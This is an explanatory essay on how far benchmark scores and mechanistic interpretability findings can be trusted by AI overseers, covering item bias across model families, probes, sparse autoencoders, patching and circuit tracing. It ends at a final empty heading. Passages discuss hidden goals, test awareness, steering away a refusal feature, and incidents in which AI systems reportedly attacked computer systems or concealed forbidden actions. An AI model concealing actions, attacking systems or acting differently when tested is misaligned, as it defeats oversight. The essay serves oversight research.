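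Newly written questions can expose contamination that DIF tests miss. Contamination means that test questions, or close variants of them, got into the training data. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out that models do significantly worse on new questions resembling GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, than on GSM8K itself, and they attribute this to probable contamination. Contamination can happen even when developers act in good faith. Developers can also overfit a popular benchmark by repeatedly choosing whichever techniques raise its score. The paper recommends that benchmark makers keep some questions private and check whether their source material is already in common training data.

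### When the cause is the model's design

A question can also be easier for one family because of how its models process text. For example, to count the r's in "raspberry", a model that receives the word as two tokens, "rasp" and "berry", must have learned how each token is spelled, while a model that processes one character at a time receives the letters directly. The two models might understand English equally well, but the first might answer 60% of letter-counting questions correctly and the second 90% (invented figures).

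Whether that gap is a fault in the test depends on what the test is for, since the statistics are the same either way. The spelling questions show DIF in a test of verbal comprehension, and an evaluator should remove them, but in a test of spelling they measure a real difference in ability that removing them would hide.

Answer formats can have similar effects. Truong and colleagues report that GSM8K marked "$7.00" wrong on a question where it accepted "$7", which penalises any family whose models usually write the cents. They estimate that about 8.8% of GSM8K questions are faulty and report that removing them moved DeepSeek-R1 from ninth to second among 11 models. The ranking warrants caution, though. R1's score reportedly rose from 80.9% to 94.6%, but removing the faulty questions could have raised it only to 88.7% even if R1 had failed them all, so something else must also have changed.

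### What tests across families have found

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for DIF among Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi models. They used five benchmarks, with answers from between 1,823 and 5,000 models on each. Their formula adds a family term to multidimensional IRT:

P(success) = σ(m + e + δ)

Here m is the contribution of the model's abilities, estimated without using family labels, and e is how easy the question is. The last term, δ, is the family's remaining advantage or disadvantage on that question. If a model would otherwise have a 50% chance of answering correctly, a δ of 1 raises it to 73%.

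They then kept the half of the questions where δ varied least between families, preserving the mix of topics and difficulty, and ranked the models again. To avoid circular reasoning, they chose the questions using models from one set of owners and ranked the models of other owners. The overall rankings barely changed, with at most 4.2% of pairs from different families swapping places. But pairs that had started within one percentage point of each other swapped 31% to 47% of the time on four of the five benchmarks, compared with 11% to 25% when random questions were removed instead. On the fifth, WinoGrande, the two rates were about the same.

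Some of this effect is unrelated to family, because close pairs within a family also swapped more often than under random removal. The excess was 7 to 18 points larger for pairs from different families. The favored family varied by benchmark, so there was no general bias toward one developer. An overseer can probably trust a ten-point gap between these families but should not draw conclusions from a gap of less than one point.

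Nobody knows what makes these questions favor one family. Two language models labelled the content of 250 pairs of questions, each containing one question with high DIF and one without, and the labels showed no consistent difference. Some apparent DIF may come from a second ability that the score doesn't account for, as the HarmBench audit suggested. Ai2 likewise found that HarmBench's copyright questions were much less closely associated with safety than its other questions.

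### Architecture or training?

Model families can differ in architecture, training data and tuning, so a difference in behavior between families doesn't show which of these caused it. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tried to separate these effects using more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Architecture accounted for about 4% of the variation in scores, and the contributor who submitted the model for about 9%. They interpret the contributor effect as mostly unrecorded differences in training and data.

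They also split each model's results into a general ability and a separate component for each benchmark. Mixture-of-experts models had lower general ability than other models with the same number of parameters, as one might expect since they use only some of their parameters for each token, but their benchmark-specific components were nearly the same. Instruction tuning strongly raised the component for following instructions and may have lowered the one for MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. In this collection, instruction tuning changed the shape of a model's profile more than the mixture-of-experts design did.

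The 4% figure might not hold for a more varied set of architectures. Tests on non-transformer models are scarce, and none of these studies reports DIF results for state-space, recurrent or diffusion models as a separate group. Any such group would also be small. Suppose ten models of each kind have equal ability, and the chance of passing a question is 80% for one kind and 50% for the other. The expected gap of 30 points is 1.5 standard errors, too little to detect even when only one question is tested. With 100 models of each kind, the same gap would be 4.7 standard errors.

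### Do all families share the same few abilities?

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) gave an early reason to think that the same profile might mean the same thing across families. Ordinary scaling laws predict performance from the amount of computation used in training, and fitting them usually requires training many models of different sizes. This study instead used about 100 public models. It found that performance across tasks depended on a few shared abilities, and that families differed only in how efficiently they turned computation into those abilities. One family might need ten times as much computation as another to reach a certain level, but two models at that level should do about equally well on a new task. This is close to measurement invariance for whole benchmarks.

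Later work supports the idea of a strong common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation across ten benchmarks, including tests of science, coding and tool use. Hardy and colleagues found that general ability rose with model size very consistently (a reliability of 0.97, where 1 is perfect), while raw benchmark scores did so much less consistently (0.53). The component specific to following instructions did not grow with size.

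A common factor is limited evidence that test scores mean the same thing across model families. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) explains that factor analysis assumes each test relates to the underlying abilities in the same way for every model. That assumption includes much of what an overseer would want to show with the analysis.

Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025), in *A Geometric Lens on LLM Abilities Through Joint Embedding Item Response Theory*, reject a single ability scale. Across 112 models, they found many questions with zero or negative discrimination, meaning that stronger models did no better than weaker ones, or did worse. They also argue that, on a single scale, stronger models should pass every question that weaker ones pass, and show that this often fails to happen. This test is too strict, because item response theory predicts only probabilities.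 If two models have independent chances of 80% and 70% of passing each question, the stronger one will still fail about a fifth of the questions the weaker one passes. The negative discriminations are better evidence against a single scale, though some could come from faulty questions.

### Equal accuracy on a Brazilian exam

In *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, Taschetto and Fileto gave ten models the multiple-choice sections of ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 had almost the same accuracy, 74.9% and 75.4%. But their estimated mathematical abilities were −0.42 and 1.69, on a scale where one unit is a standard deviation among human candidates. GPT-4o made up the difference in the other three subjects.

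Plain accuracy by subject would have shown the same thing, since GPT-4o got 30% of the mathematics questions right and R1 got 68%. Averaging over subjects hid the gap. R1 also differed from DeepSeek V3, a model of the same size without R1's reasoning training. V3 got 36% in mathematics but did better than R1 in natural sciences, 78% to 67%. An overseer therefore can't assume that one developer's models of the same size have the same profile.

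The ability estimates use question properties calculated from human candidates, so they also assume that those properties hold for models. Llama 4 Scout got fewer mathematics questions right than Llama 4 Maverick (27% versus 32%) but received a much higher ability estimate (0.80 versus −0.62). Either the properties calculated from people describe these models poorly or the published table contains an error.

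Personality questionnaires have clearly failed to measure the same traits in models as in people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews a 2023 study of three language models by Dorner and colleagues. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not group into the five traits found in people. This was true even when the answers passed the usual consistency check, so a model can have a consistent personality score that doesn't measure the human trait.

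### For agents, the score belongs to the whole system

An agent's results depend on its model, tools and instructions. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* shows how much the whole system can matter. It sorts agents' actions into ten kinds, such as planning, reasoning and executing, and uses a language model to label each step in an agent's records. The researchers profiled three agent systems from 100 records each. Two of them, SWE-Agent and HyperAgent, fix software bugs.

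| Share of labelled actions | SWE-Agent | HyperAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Executing | 29.5% | 17.3% |
| Reasoning | 15.7% | 24.0% |
| Reflecting | 3.7% | 4.7% |

The researchers suggest that the systems' workflows and the particular bugs may explain the difference, so it doesn't show that one underlying model is more thoughtful than the other. The third system, AG2, solved mathematics problems and spent 13.6% of its actions evaluating its work, a larger share than the other two, possibly in part because it was instructed to verify its answers.

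An evaluator has to run each model with each set of tools to separate the model's effect from that of the rest of the system. Suppose model X completes 60% of tasks with one set and 40% with another, while model Y completes 45% and 55%. Neither model is better overall, but a test with only one set would make one look better. An overseer can set a threshold for the system that people will use, but has to test again if the developer changes the tools.

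### Many benchmarks don't define what they measure

The spelling example showed that an evaluator can't tell bias from a real difference without knowing what a test is meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues investigated how often benchmark makers state this. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure.

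| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they measured | 78.2% |
| Treated it as a combination of several abilities | 61.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Reused data from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Required a structured answer format, such as JSON | 21.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who assessed the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences. Still, for about a fifth of the benchmarks, an overseer would have to decide what the test measures before looking for DIF. The structured formats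 are an obvious place to look for it, since a model family with more practice at producing JSON could score higher for that reason alone.

### Before using one threshold for two families

Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model whose measured ability in dangerous biology is above 0.3. In the earlier example with leaked questions, family B would need them and the equally able family A would not. That error only leads to unnecessary precautions. It would be worse if a family lost marks for its answer format, because a dangerous model could then stay below the threshold.

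The regulator should first make sure that both families were tested with equivalent instructions, tools and grading, and that the questions measure one ability. The DIF tests then need anchor questions that the regulator has independent reason to trust, such as new ones with simple answer formats. If removing the flagged questions moves no model across the threshold, the remaining DIF matters little for this decision. Models close to the threshold need more questions or a margin of safety.

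Test results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. *The Moving Target* followed Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma through three generations each, and found that scores on trust benchmarks changed between generations by much more than chance would explain. According to Truong and colleagues, GPT-3.5's estimated safety rose from −0.63 in January 2023 to 0.99 in June, then fell to 0.02 in November. With a safety threshold of 0.5, the June version would have passed and the November version would have failed, though both were called GPT-3.5.

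If only one model has a new architecture, the evaluator has no group to compare but can still use the model's answers to check whether the scale fits it. The evaluator can sort the questions by topic and format, then compare the model's success rate on each set with the rate its θ predicts. If the prediction for 400 questions is 60% and the model gets 50%, the result is about four standard errors below the prediction. This wouldn't show whether the model lacks a separate ability or the questions work differently for it. Either way, the regulator would need to recalibrate the scale before applying the threshold to that model.

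## What does mechanistic interpretability establish about a single model?

When a model scores below its predicted level, its answers alone can't show whether it lacks an ability or has it and fails to use it. Researchers with white-box access can look for the cause inside the network, but what they can claim depends on the experiment. Barez and colleagues stress that changing a behavior through an intervention is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism behind it. The table ranks four claims from weakest to strongest.

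| Claim | What researchers have to do | Usual methods |
|---|---|---|
| The network's activity contains certain information | Read the information off | Probes, sparse autoencoders |
| The information affects behavior | Alter it and watch the output | Patching, ablation, steering |
| A particular circuit is enough for the behavior | Disable everything else | Circuit discovery with ablation |
| Nothing else in the network produces the behavior | Rule out every other route | None yet for large models |

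### Reading information from the activity

For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called an activation vector. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. Attention blocks mostly bring in information from other tokens, while feed-forward blocks (MLPs) process each token separately and often retrieve facts. Because the vector is a running sum, researchers can split it into the contributions of individual components, which is one reason transformers suit this kind of analysis.

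A simple probe takes the activation vector h and calculates

P(property) = σ(w · h + c)

The weights w set how much each entry of the vector counts, and c is a constant. To find out whether a network represents a carry, researchers would train the probe on sums labelled "carry" or "no carry" and test it on new ones. Probes take little compute, but Naseem (2026) warns in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* that they may extract information in a way unrelated to the model's own computations. A sufficiently flexible probe could itself compute the carry from the digits.

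A probe also detects only what somebody thought to look for. Inspecting neurons one by one doesn't solve this, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions. For example, two numbers can hold three features if each feature has its own direction in a plane, 120 degrees from the others. When one feature is active with strength 1, a measurement along its direction gives 1 and a measurement along either of the others gives −0.5, so the active feature is easy to identify. When all three are equally active, they cancel out and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once.

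Sparse autoencoders use that condition to separate the features. An autoencoder is a small network trained to reproduce its input, in this case the activation vector h:

f = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Df + c

Loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first line turns h into a much longer list f of feature strengths, and ReLU sets every negative value to zero. The second line rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions in D, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Training minimizes a loss made up of the reconstruction error and a penalty on the total strength of the features, which pushes most strengths to zero.

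The number λ sets how heavily the loss weighs total feature strength against error. Suppose one description of a vector has an error of 2 and a total feature strength of 20, and a sparser one has an error of 5 and a total strength of 8. With λ = 0.1, the losses are 4 and 5.8, so training favors the detailed description. With λ = 0.5, they are 12 and 9, so it favors the sparser one. The features therefore depend partly on the researchers' choice of λ.

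The features an autoencoder finds can also depend on chance. Two autoencoders trained on the same activity from different random starting points may find different features, a problem that Barez and colleagues list among the method's known failings. A feature that passes a causal test is informative even if another run missed it. But an overseer can't treat the features from one run as a complete list, so the absence of a feature labeled "deception" doesn't show that the network has no representation of deception. The labels are uncertain too. Researchers usually get them from the texts that activate a feature most strongly, often with a language model writing the description, and a description that fits those texts may not fit others.

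The team led by Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that the autoencoders' reconstruction error shows no sign of disappearing, and that nobody knows how much error is acceptable. The team had predicted that probes built on sparse features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders did help researchers find things they weren't looking for, such as features that register whether a model knows facts about a person or place. The team concluded that researchers who already know what they want to study are better off collecting examples of it than using sparse autoencoders.

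### Altering the activity

Activation patching tests whether information in a component affects the output. For example, 147 + 241 = 388 and 147 + 261 = 408. The second sum has a carry from the middle column, so its answer starts with 4 instead of 3. Researchers run the model on both sums and record its activations. They then run it on 147 + 241 again, replace the output of one attention head with that head's output from the other sum, and check whether the model becomes more likely to start its answer with 4.

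Suppose the model gives the digit 4 a probability of 2% on the first sum and 90% on the second, and the patch raises the 2% to 68%. The patch has restored (68 − 2)/(90 − 2), or 75%, of the difference. Repeating this for every component and layer shows where in the model the carry matters. Naseem's survey calls patching the gold standard for causal attribution, though it takes a lot of compute.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the behavior disappears, it depended on that component. If the behavior survives, the result is harder to interpret, because other components may have compensated. Suppose two attention heads can each supply the carry in an addition problem. Removing both causes errors but removing either one alone does not, so a search that removes one component at a time would miss both. Google DeepMind lists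 this self-repair among the reasons why full reverse-engineering still seems far off.

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a feature's direction to the activation vector or subtracting it. A successful steering experiment shows that the direction affects the behavior, but the network may also represent the same concept in other ways. Barez and colleagues give refusal as an example. Researchers have found a single direction that turns refusal on and off, but that direction may be only part of how a model represents refusal.

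### A withheld answer, from hypothesis to test

In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used several of these methods to explain a simple behavior in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly answered all 129 of their questions, each of which had two possible answers. When they began each prompt with a statement suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

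The model's perfect score without the harmful statement rules out the possibility that it scored 48.1% because it didn't know the subject and was guessing. An evaluator needs only black-box access to obtain that perfect score, but it doesn't explain what happens to the knowledge when the harmful statement is present. The model might come to treat the wrong answer as true in a harmful context, or it might still represent the right answer but fail to carry it through to its output.

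The researchers looked at attention, which normally brings the correct option forward. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. Each comparison gives a score s, and a token's share of the head's attention is eˢ divided by the sum of eˢ over all the tokens. If the correct option has a score of 2 and the wrong one a score of 0, their shares are 88% and 12%. Lowering the correct option's score by 2 makes the shares equal. (These scores are invented.)

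Goel and colleagues found an effect of this kind, in which harm-detecting features on the key side interacted with refusal features on the query side and reduced attention to the correct answer. If this explanation was right, weakening the refusal signal should bring the correct answers back. When the researchers turned down a single refusal feature, the model recovered about 58 of the 67 lost answers, and accuracy rose to 93%.

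The experiment is strong evidence that the refusal feature contributes to the errors. It is weaker evidence that the feature acts through these attention heads, since it could also influence the answer by other routes. The restored accuracy doesn't show that the identified parts are enough by themselves, because the rest of the network was still running. About nine questions also remained wrong. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

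### Does the circuit work by itself?

Researchers show that a circuit is enough to produce a behavior by disabling everything outside it and checking whether the behavior remains. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different outputs.

In 2022, researchers found a circuit in a small GPT-2 model for completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit contains more than two dozen attention heads. Gao (2025), in *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, points out that these heads have over 1,500 channels in total, 64 each, and that the analysis doesn't try to explain the MLPs. Gao's team at OpenAI has since trained sparse models, which can use only a few of their possible connections. In these models, about half a dozen channels and neurons account for behaviors of roughly similar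 complexity, and a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day.

How researchers disable the rest of the network affects how much the test proves. If they replace each outside component's output with its average over similar sentences about two people, that average may still carry the information that the next word should be a name, and the circuit can use it even though those components are supposed to be disabled. Gao's team used averages over the full range of training text, which removes most of this information. Gao acknowledges that stricter tests exist, and that neurons picked at random from these models are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. The team also built its models to be interpretable, so the results don't show that circuits in ordinary models are as simple, though Gao expects the techniques to extend to them.

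### Tracing a circuit through a replacement model

Anthropic's circuit tracing gives up some of this rigor to handle much larger models. Researchers train transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. They replace the MLPs with the transcoders to produce a replacement model whose parts are easier to interpret. For a particular prompt, they keep the original attention patterns fixed and add an error term wherever the replacement's activity differs from the original's.

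With attention fixed, one feature's contribution to another is its strength multiplied by a weight. Suppose a feature receives a total input of 2.0. An earlier feature with strength 3 and weight 0.5 supplies 1.5 of it, and other features supply 0.1. The error term supplies the remaining 0.4, so one fifth of the input is unexplained. The researchers draw a graph of only the largest contributions, from the words of the prompt to the next token.

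The error terms make the replacement model reproduce the original's output on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models go through the same steps. A transcoder might map a memorised pair of digits directly to the carry, while the original computes it over several layers. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem and list it as one of the field's open problems.

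The best available approach is to treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model. If the graph indicates that a feature causes the model to write 4, suppressing that feature in the original model should make 4 less likely. A successful test supports the steps it covers, but it doesn't show whether the error terms contain another mechanism.

Each graph also explains only one token. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for finding circuits share this limit, and that summarising the computation behind a long response remains difficult. A response of 1,000 tokens would need 1,000 graphs, and an agent may write far more tokens in one task.

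### Many explanations for one network

A circuit that matches a model perfectly may not be the only explanation of it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

The researchers first switched off different parts of the network and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR without error. They then checked which logical operations, such as AND or OR, each neuron in a circuit could represent, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit.

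They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", for example, or as "A without B, or B without A". To test whether a group of neurons carries out a step of an algorithm, the researchers changed the value of that step and made the corresponding change to the neurons. A perfect score means the algorithm and the network give the same output after every such change. Both algorithms they tried got perfect scores, at 159 different places in total.

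The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logical functions reduced the number but still left more than one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

These counts exaggerate the variety, since two circuits that differ by a single connection count separately. But such near-duplicates don't explain how two different algorithms could both fit perfectly. Méloux and colleagues consider several replies. Researchers could prefer the simplest circuit, but in these experiments that didn't narrow the choice to one. They could require an explanation to account for all of the network's activity and justify whatever it omits, or to pass several kinds of test. Language models may also behave differently from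 tiny networks, but someone would have to show why the problem disappears at scale.

Another reply is that several explanations are acceptable if all of them predict the model's behavior and help people control it. This is reasonable for XOR, which has only four possible inputs, so every correct explanation predicts the same outputs. A language model has too many possible inputs to test, and two explanations that predict the same outputs on a thousand test prompts may predict different outputs on the next one. An overseer therefore needs to know whether the explanations differ about the behavior in question. If one explanation is that a model refuses because it recognizes harm, and another is that it reacts to certain words, the overseer should test harmful requests that avoid those words.

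### Why absence is the hardest thing to show

An overseer who wants to say that a model can't design a pathogen, or has no motive to deceive its users, must establish the last claim in the table. Finding a circuit that produces harmless behavior doesn't rule out another that produces harmful behavior on different inputs. Disabling a harmful circuit doesn't necessarily remove the ability either, because other circuits may also produce it. In the XOR network, each of 85 circuits could compute XOR alone.

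Researchers can test every combination of kept and cut connections only in very small networks. The XOR network has 18 connections, which give 262,144 combinations. Two layers of 128 neurons each have 16,384 connections between them, and each additional connection doubles the number of combinations. In large models, researchers have to use shortcuts that may miss a mechanism spread over many components.

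A failed search is evidence of absence if the method usually succeeds when there is something to find. Researchers can measure how often it succeeds by training a hidden goal into a model and asking others who don't know the goal to find it. Google DeepMind recommends this exercise as a test of real understanding. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain hidden goal. If a search finds nothing, that chance falls to about 1% with a method that finds 90% of such goals, and to about 5% with one that finds half. This calculation assumes that planted goals are as easy to find as goals that arise in ordinary training, which may not be true.

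### Full understanding or useful partial tools

Some researchers still aim to understand networks completely, partly because hidden mechanisms are difficult to rule out. Gao compares behavioral testing to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a proper debugger, which can expose many wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. Gao proposes starting with a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, from 2018, and using the lessons to attempt GPT-2.

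Gao thinks progress is measurable because every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding that researchers can devise, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. These scores also show how far the field is from being able to certify a current model.

A commenter on Gao's post questions whether the goal makes sense. The commenter argues that no person could hold all the detail of a large network in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the network invalidates the answer. The commenter also asks how the goal differs from the pragmatic approach if it is only to give better-supported answers.

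Google DeepMind's team chose that approach after more ambitious work, including its own, made disappointing progress. It now picks a problem with a checkable result, tries the simplest methods first, and uses complicated ones only if those fail. Its main example comes from Anthropic, whose researchers reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested by subtracting a single direction from its internal activity. They derived the direction from one pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. In 2025, the podcaster Robert Wiblin said in his introduction to an interview with Nanda that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. But the team itself calls full reverse-engineering one bet among several and doesn't rule out that it could work with more time and money.

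Newer tools fit the pragmatic pattern. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their audit findings by independent methods. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the Jacobian lens, a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Discarding noisy data made the lens more reliable at picking up the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

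Barez and colleagues, who surveyed methods up to mid-2026, say the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes AI systems safer is largely untested. Researchers still often accept an explanation because it seems plausible, and Barez and colleagues consider better evaluation methods and safety benchmarks the field's most pressing need. They also warn that finding a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over the behavior. Mechanistic analysis takes a lot of computing power and researchers' time, although language models now do part of the work, such as labelling features.

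Anthropic has also moved away from full understanding as its main goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that the company's interpretability team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for an overseer to read. Another is a series of incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in the situation led to its decision. Reading the model's activity, and confirming that reading with an intervention, can help answer these questions about particular actions without a complete account of the network.

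## Do mechanistic findings carry over from one model to another?

If investigators work out why a model tried to cover up a forbidden action, they can reuse the explanation for a successor that does the same thing only if the two networks are similar internally. Barez and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses about this similarity. Weak universality means that different models learn the same algorithms, though they may encode them differently. Strong universality means that their internal representations also converge on a common form. Features and circuits that recur across models support the weak version, but the evidence for the strong version comes mostly from similarity measures whose results have proved fragile.

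### What makes two circuits the same?

Researchers often describe a circuit as a list of components, such as head 1 in layer 3 and head 2 in layer 4. This list can't be applied to another model, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. If a developer trains the same architecture twice on the same data from different random starting points, head 1 in layer 3 need not have the same function in both models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways circuits in two models might correspond.

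| Axis | The circuits correspond if their components |
|---|---|
| Function | do the same job |
| Position | are at a similar depth, such as halfway through the network |
| Development | appear at a similar point in training |
| Relation | interact with other components in the same way |
| Configuration | occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations |

Trott treats a shared function as the minimum for considering two circuits the same. A match on the other axes makes it more likely that they are the same, and a mismatch may show how the models differ.

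To try out the scheme, Trott studied previous-token heads, attention heads that attend mainly to the token just before the current one. Trott used models from Pythia, an open family that includes published copies saved during training. They came in four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs of each size, each using a different random seed. For every head, Trott measured the average share of attention on the previous token across ten English stories.

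Previous-token heads appeared at nearly the same point in all four model sizes, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion of the 300 billion tokens each model trained on. One curve fitted to all four sizes explained 95% of the variation in the heads' strength during training. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier and became stronger.

The heads' positions were less predictable. In the smallest model, the heads tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others, and their positions varied even more between model sizes. Somebody who had studied one Pythia model could predict when such a head would form in another, but would still have to search for where it was.

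Trott deliberately chose an easy case, with a simple component and models that shared a design and training data. The study measured where heads attend, not what they contribute to the output. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, a 2026 study discussed below, distinguishes between the two in its title.

### One behavior, two algorithms

Models that behave identically can still compute their answers differently. In 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small networks on modular addition, in which sums wrap around as hours do. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. Some networks placed the numbers around a circle and added their angles. On the clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°, which add up to 420°, the same direction as 60°, where the 2 is.

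Other networks also used a circle but worked from the midpoint between the two numbers. The midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 210°, and doubling that angle gives 420° again. Unlike adding angles, this method fails on a single circle for pairs such as 9 and 3, whose midpoint is the center and so has no direction. The network needs additional circles with different spacings to handle such pairs.

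Small changes in a network's settings or initial weights could change which algorithm it learned, and some networks ran several in parallel. An overseer who had studied a network that adds angles would have no reason to check how the next network handles numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The XOR networks in the previous section presented a different problem, because several explanations fitted the same network.

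### Induction in a transformer and in Mamba

Induction, which continues a sequence that has appeared before, is the best candidate for a mechanism that most language models share. If a text mentions "Dr Okafor" and later has another "Dr", the model predicts "Okafor". In a transformer, a previous-token head first records at "Okafor" that the token before it was "Dr". When the model reaches the second "Dr", an induction head attends to the position with that record and copies its token.

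Trott reviews evidence that induction heads match across models on four of the five axes. They do the same job in models of many sizes, develop at similar times, tend to be at similar relative depths, and work with a previous-token head. There is also good reason to expect them, since detecting repetition helps a model predict the next token in almost any text.

Mamba has no attention heads, so it must do this some other way. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared a small Mamba model with Pythia-160M. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of both models and ran a million tokens of text through them. They then matched each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature whose strength rose and fell most similarly. They repeated the comparison with another Pythia model in place of Mamba, and with a second set of autoencoders trained on the original Pythia model.

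| Compared with the original Pythia features | Average correlation of the best match |
|---|---|
| New autoencoders, same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Pythia trained from another random seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

The 0.81 is effectively the highest correlation to expect, since only the autoencoders changed. Replacing the transformer with Mamba lowered the correlation by only 0.02 more than retraining the transformer did. Searching among so many features will always turn up some matches by chance, but a similar search among individual neurons found almost no similarity between the two models. Matched features also tended to be at the same relative depth. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the recurrent model RWKV, and the results supported the same conclusion.

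The two models shared training text and a tokenizer, though, so they had more in common than most model families do. The closest matches were also mostly simple features that respond to a particular token, such as a digit or word ending. Features for more complex themes, which would presumably include one for deceiving the user, typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

The researchers then traced induction in Mamba by replacing activity along chosen paths. The most important state was in layer 17 of 24. A short convolution, which blends each token with the few before it, joined the equivalents of "Dr" and "Okafor" and stored the pair for later lookup. Mamba uses the same algorithm as the transformer but carries it out with different parts. It wrote the information into its state one token late, at the position after "Okafor", and the researchers don't know why.

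The explanation therefore carries over better than any intervention based on it. An overseer who blocks induction in a transformer by disabling an attention head can't do the same in Mamba, which has no attention heads, and editing Mamba's state at "Okafor" would be one token too early. Wang and colleagues also judged the similarity of the two circuits by inspection rather than measuring it.

### More complex tasks and newer transformers

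Other comparisons have found partial agreement. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for modular arithmetic were 52% to 82% similar in structure across the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families. It cautions that calling such circuits universal would require much broader evidence.

Mechanisms differ between models partly because the models use different types of attention. In multi-head attention, each head computes its own keys and values. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values to save memory. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) examined induction, factual recall and the Mary-and-John sentences described earlier in models of six sizes, from 160 million to 7 billion parameters. In the grouped-query models, one or two heads accounted for most of the performance on each task.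 In the multi-head models, performance depended on tens to hundreds of heads, and the most important ones changed between easy and hard inputs.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that circuits for tasks that combine several steps differed between architectures with about 1 billion parameters. If that is also true of the largest models, a circuit found in Llama 3 70B would not transfer to Mistral Large or Claude, and each model would need its own analysis. The paper suggests that broader regularities may still carry over. In OLMoE, its only mixture-of-experts model, these circuits relied on previous-token heads. The same may be true of all mixture-of-experts models of that size, but one model is too few to tell.

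Some of these differences may come from the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task, such as the Mary-and-John sentences with three people instead of two. Each variant's circuit also explained the model's behavior on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. If rewording a task can change the circuit, researchers who compare two models need to give them the same prompts. They should also check that the circuit still explains the first model's behavior after rewording before expecting to find it in the second.

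### Do models come to represent the world alike?

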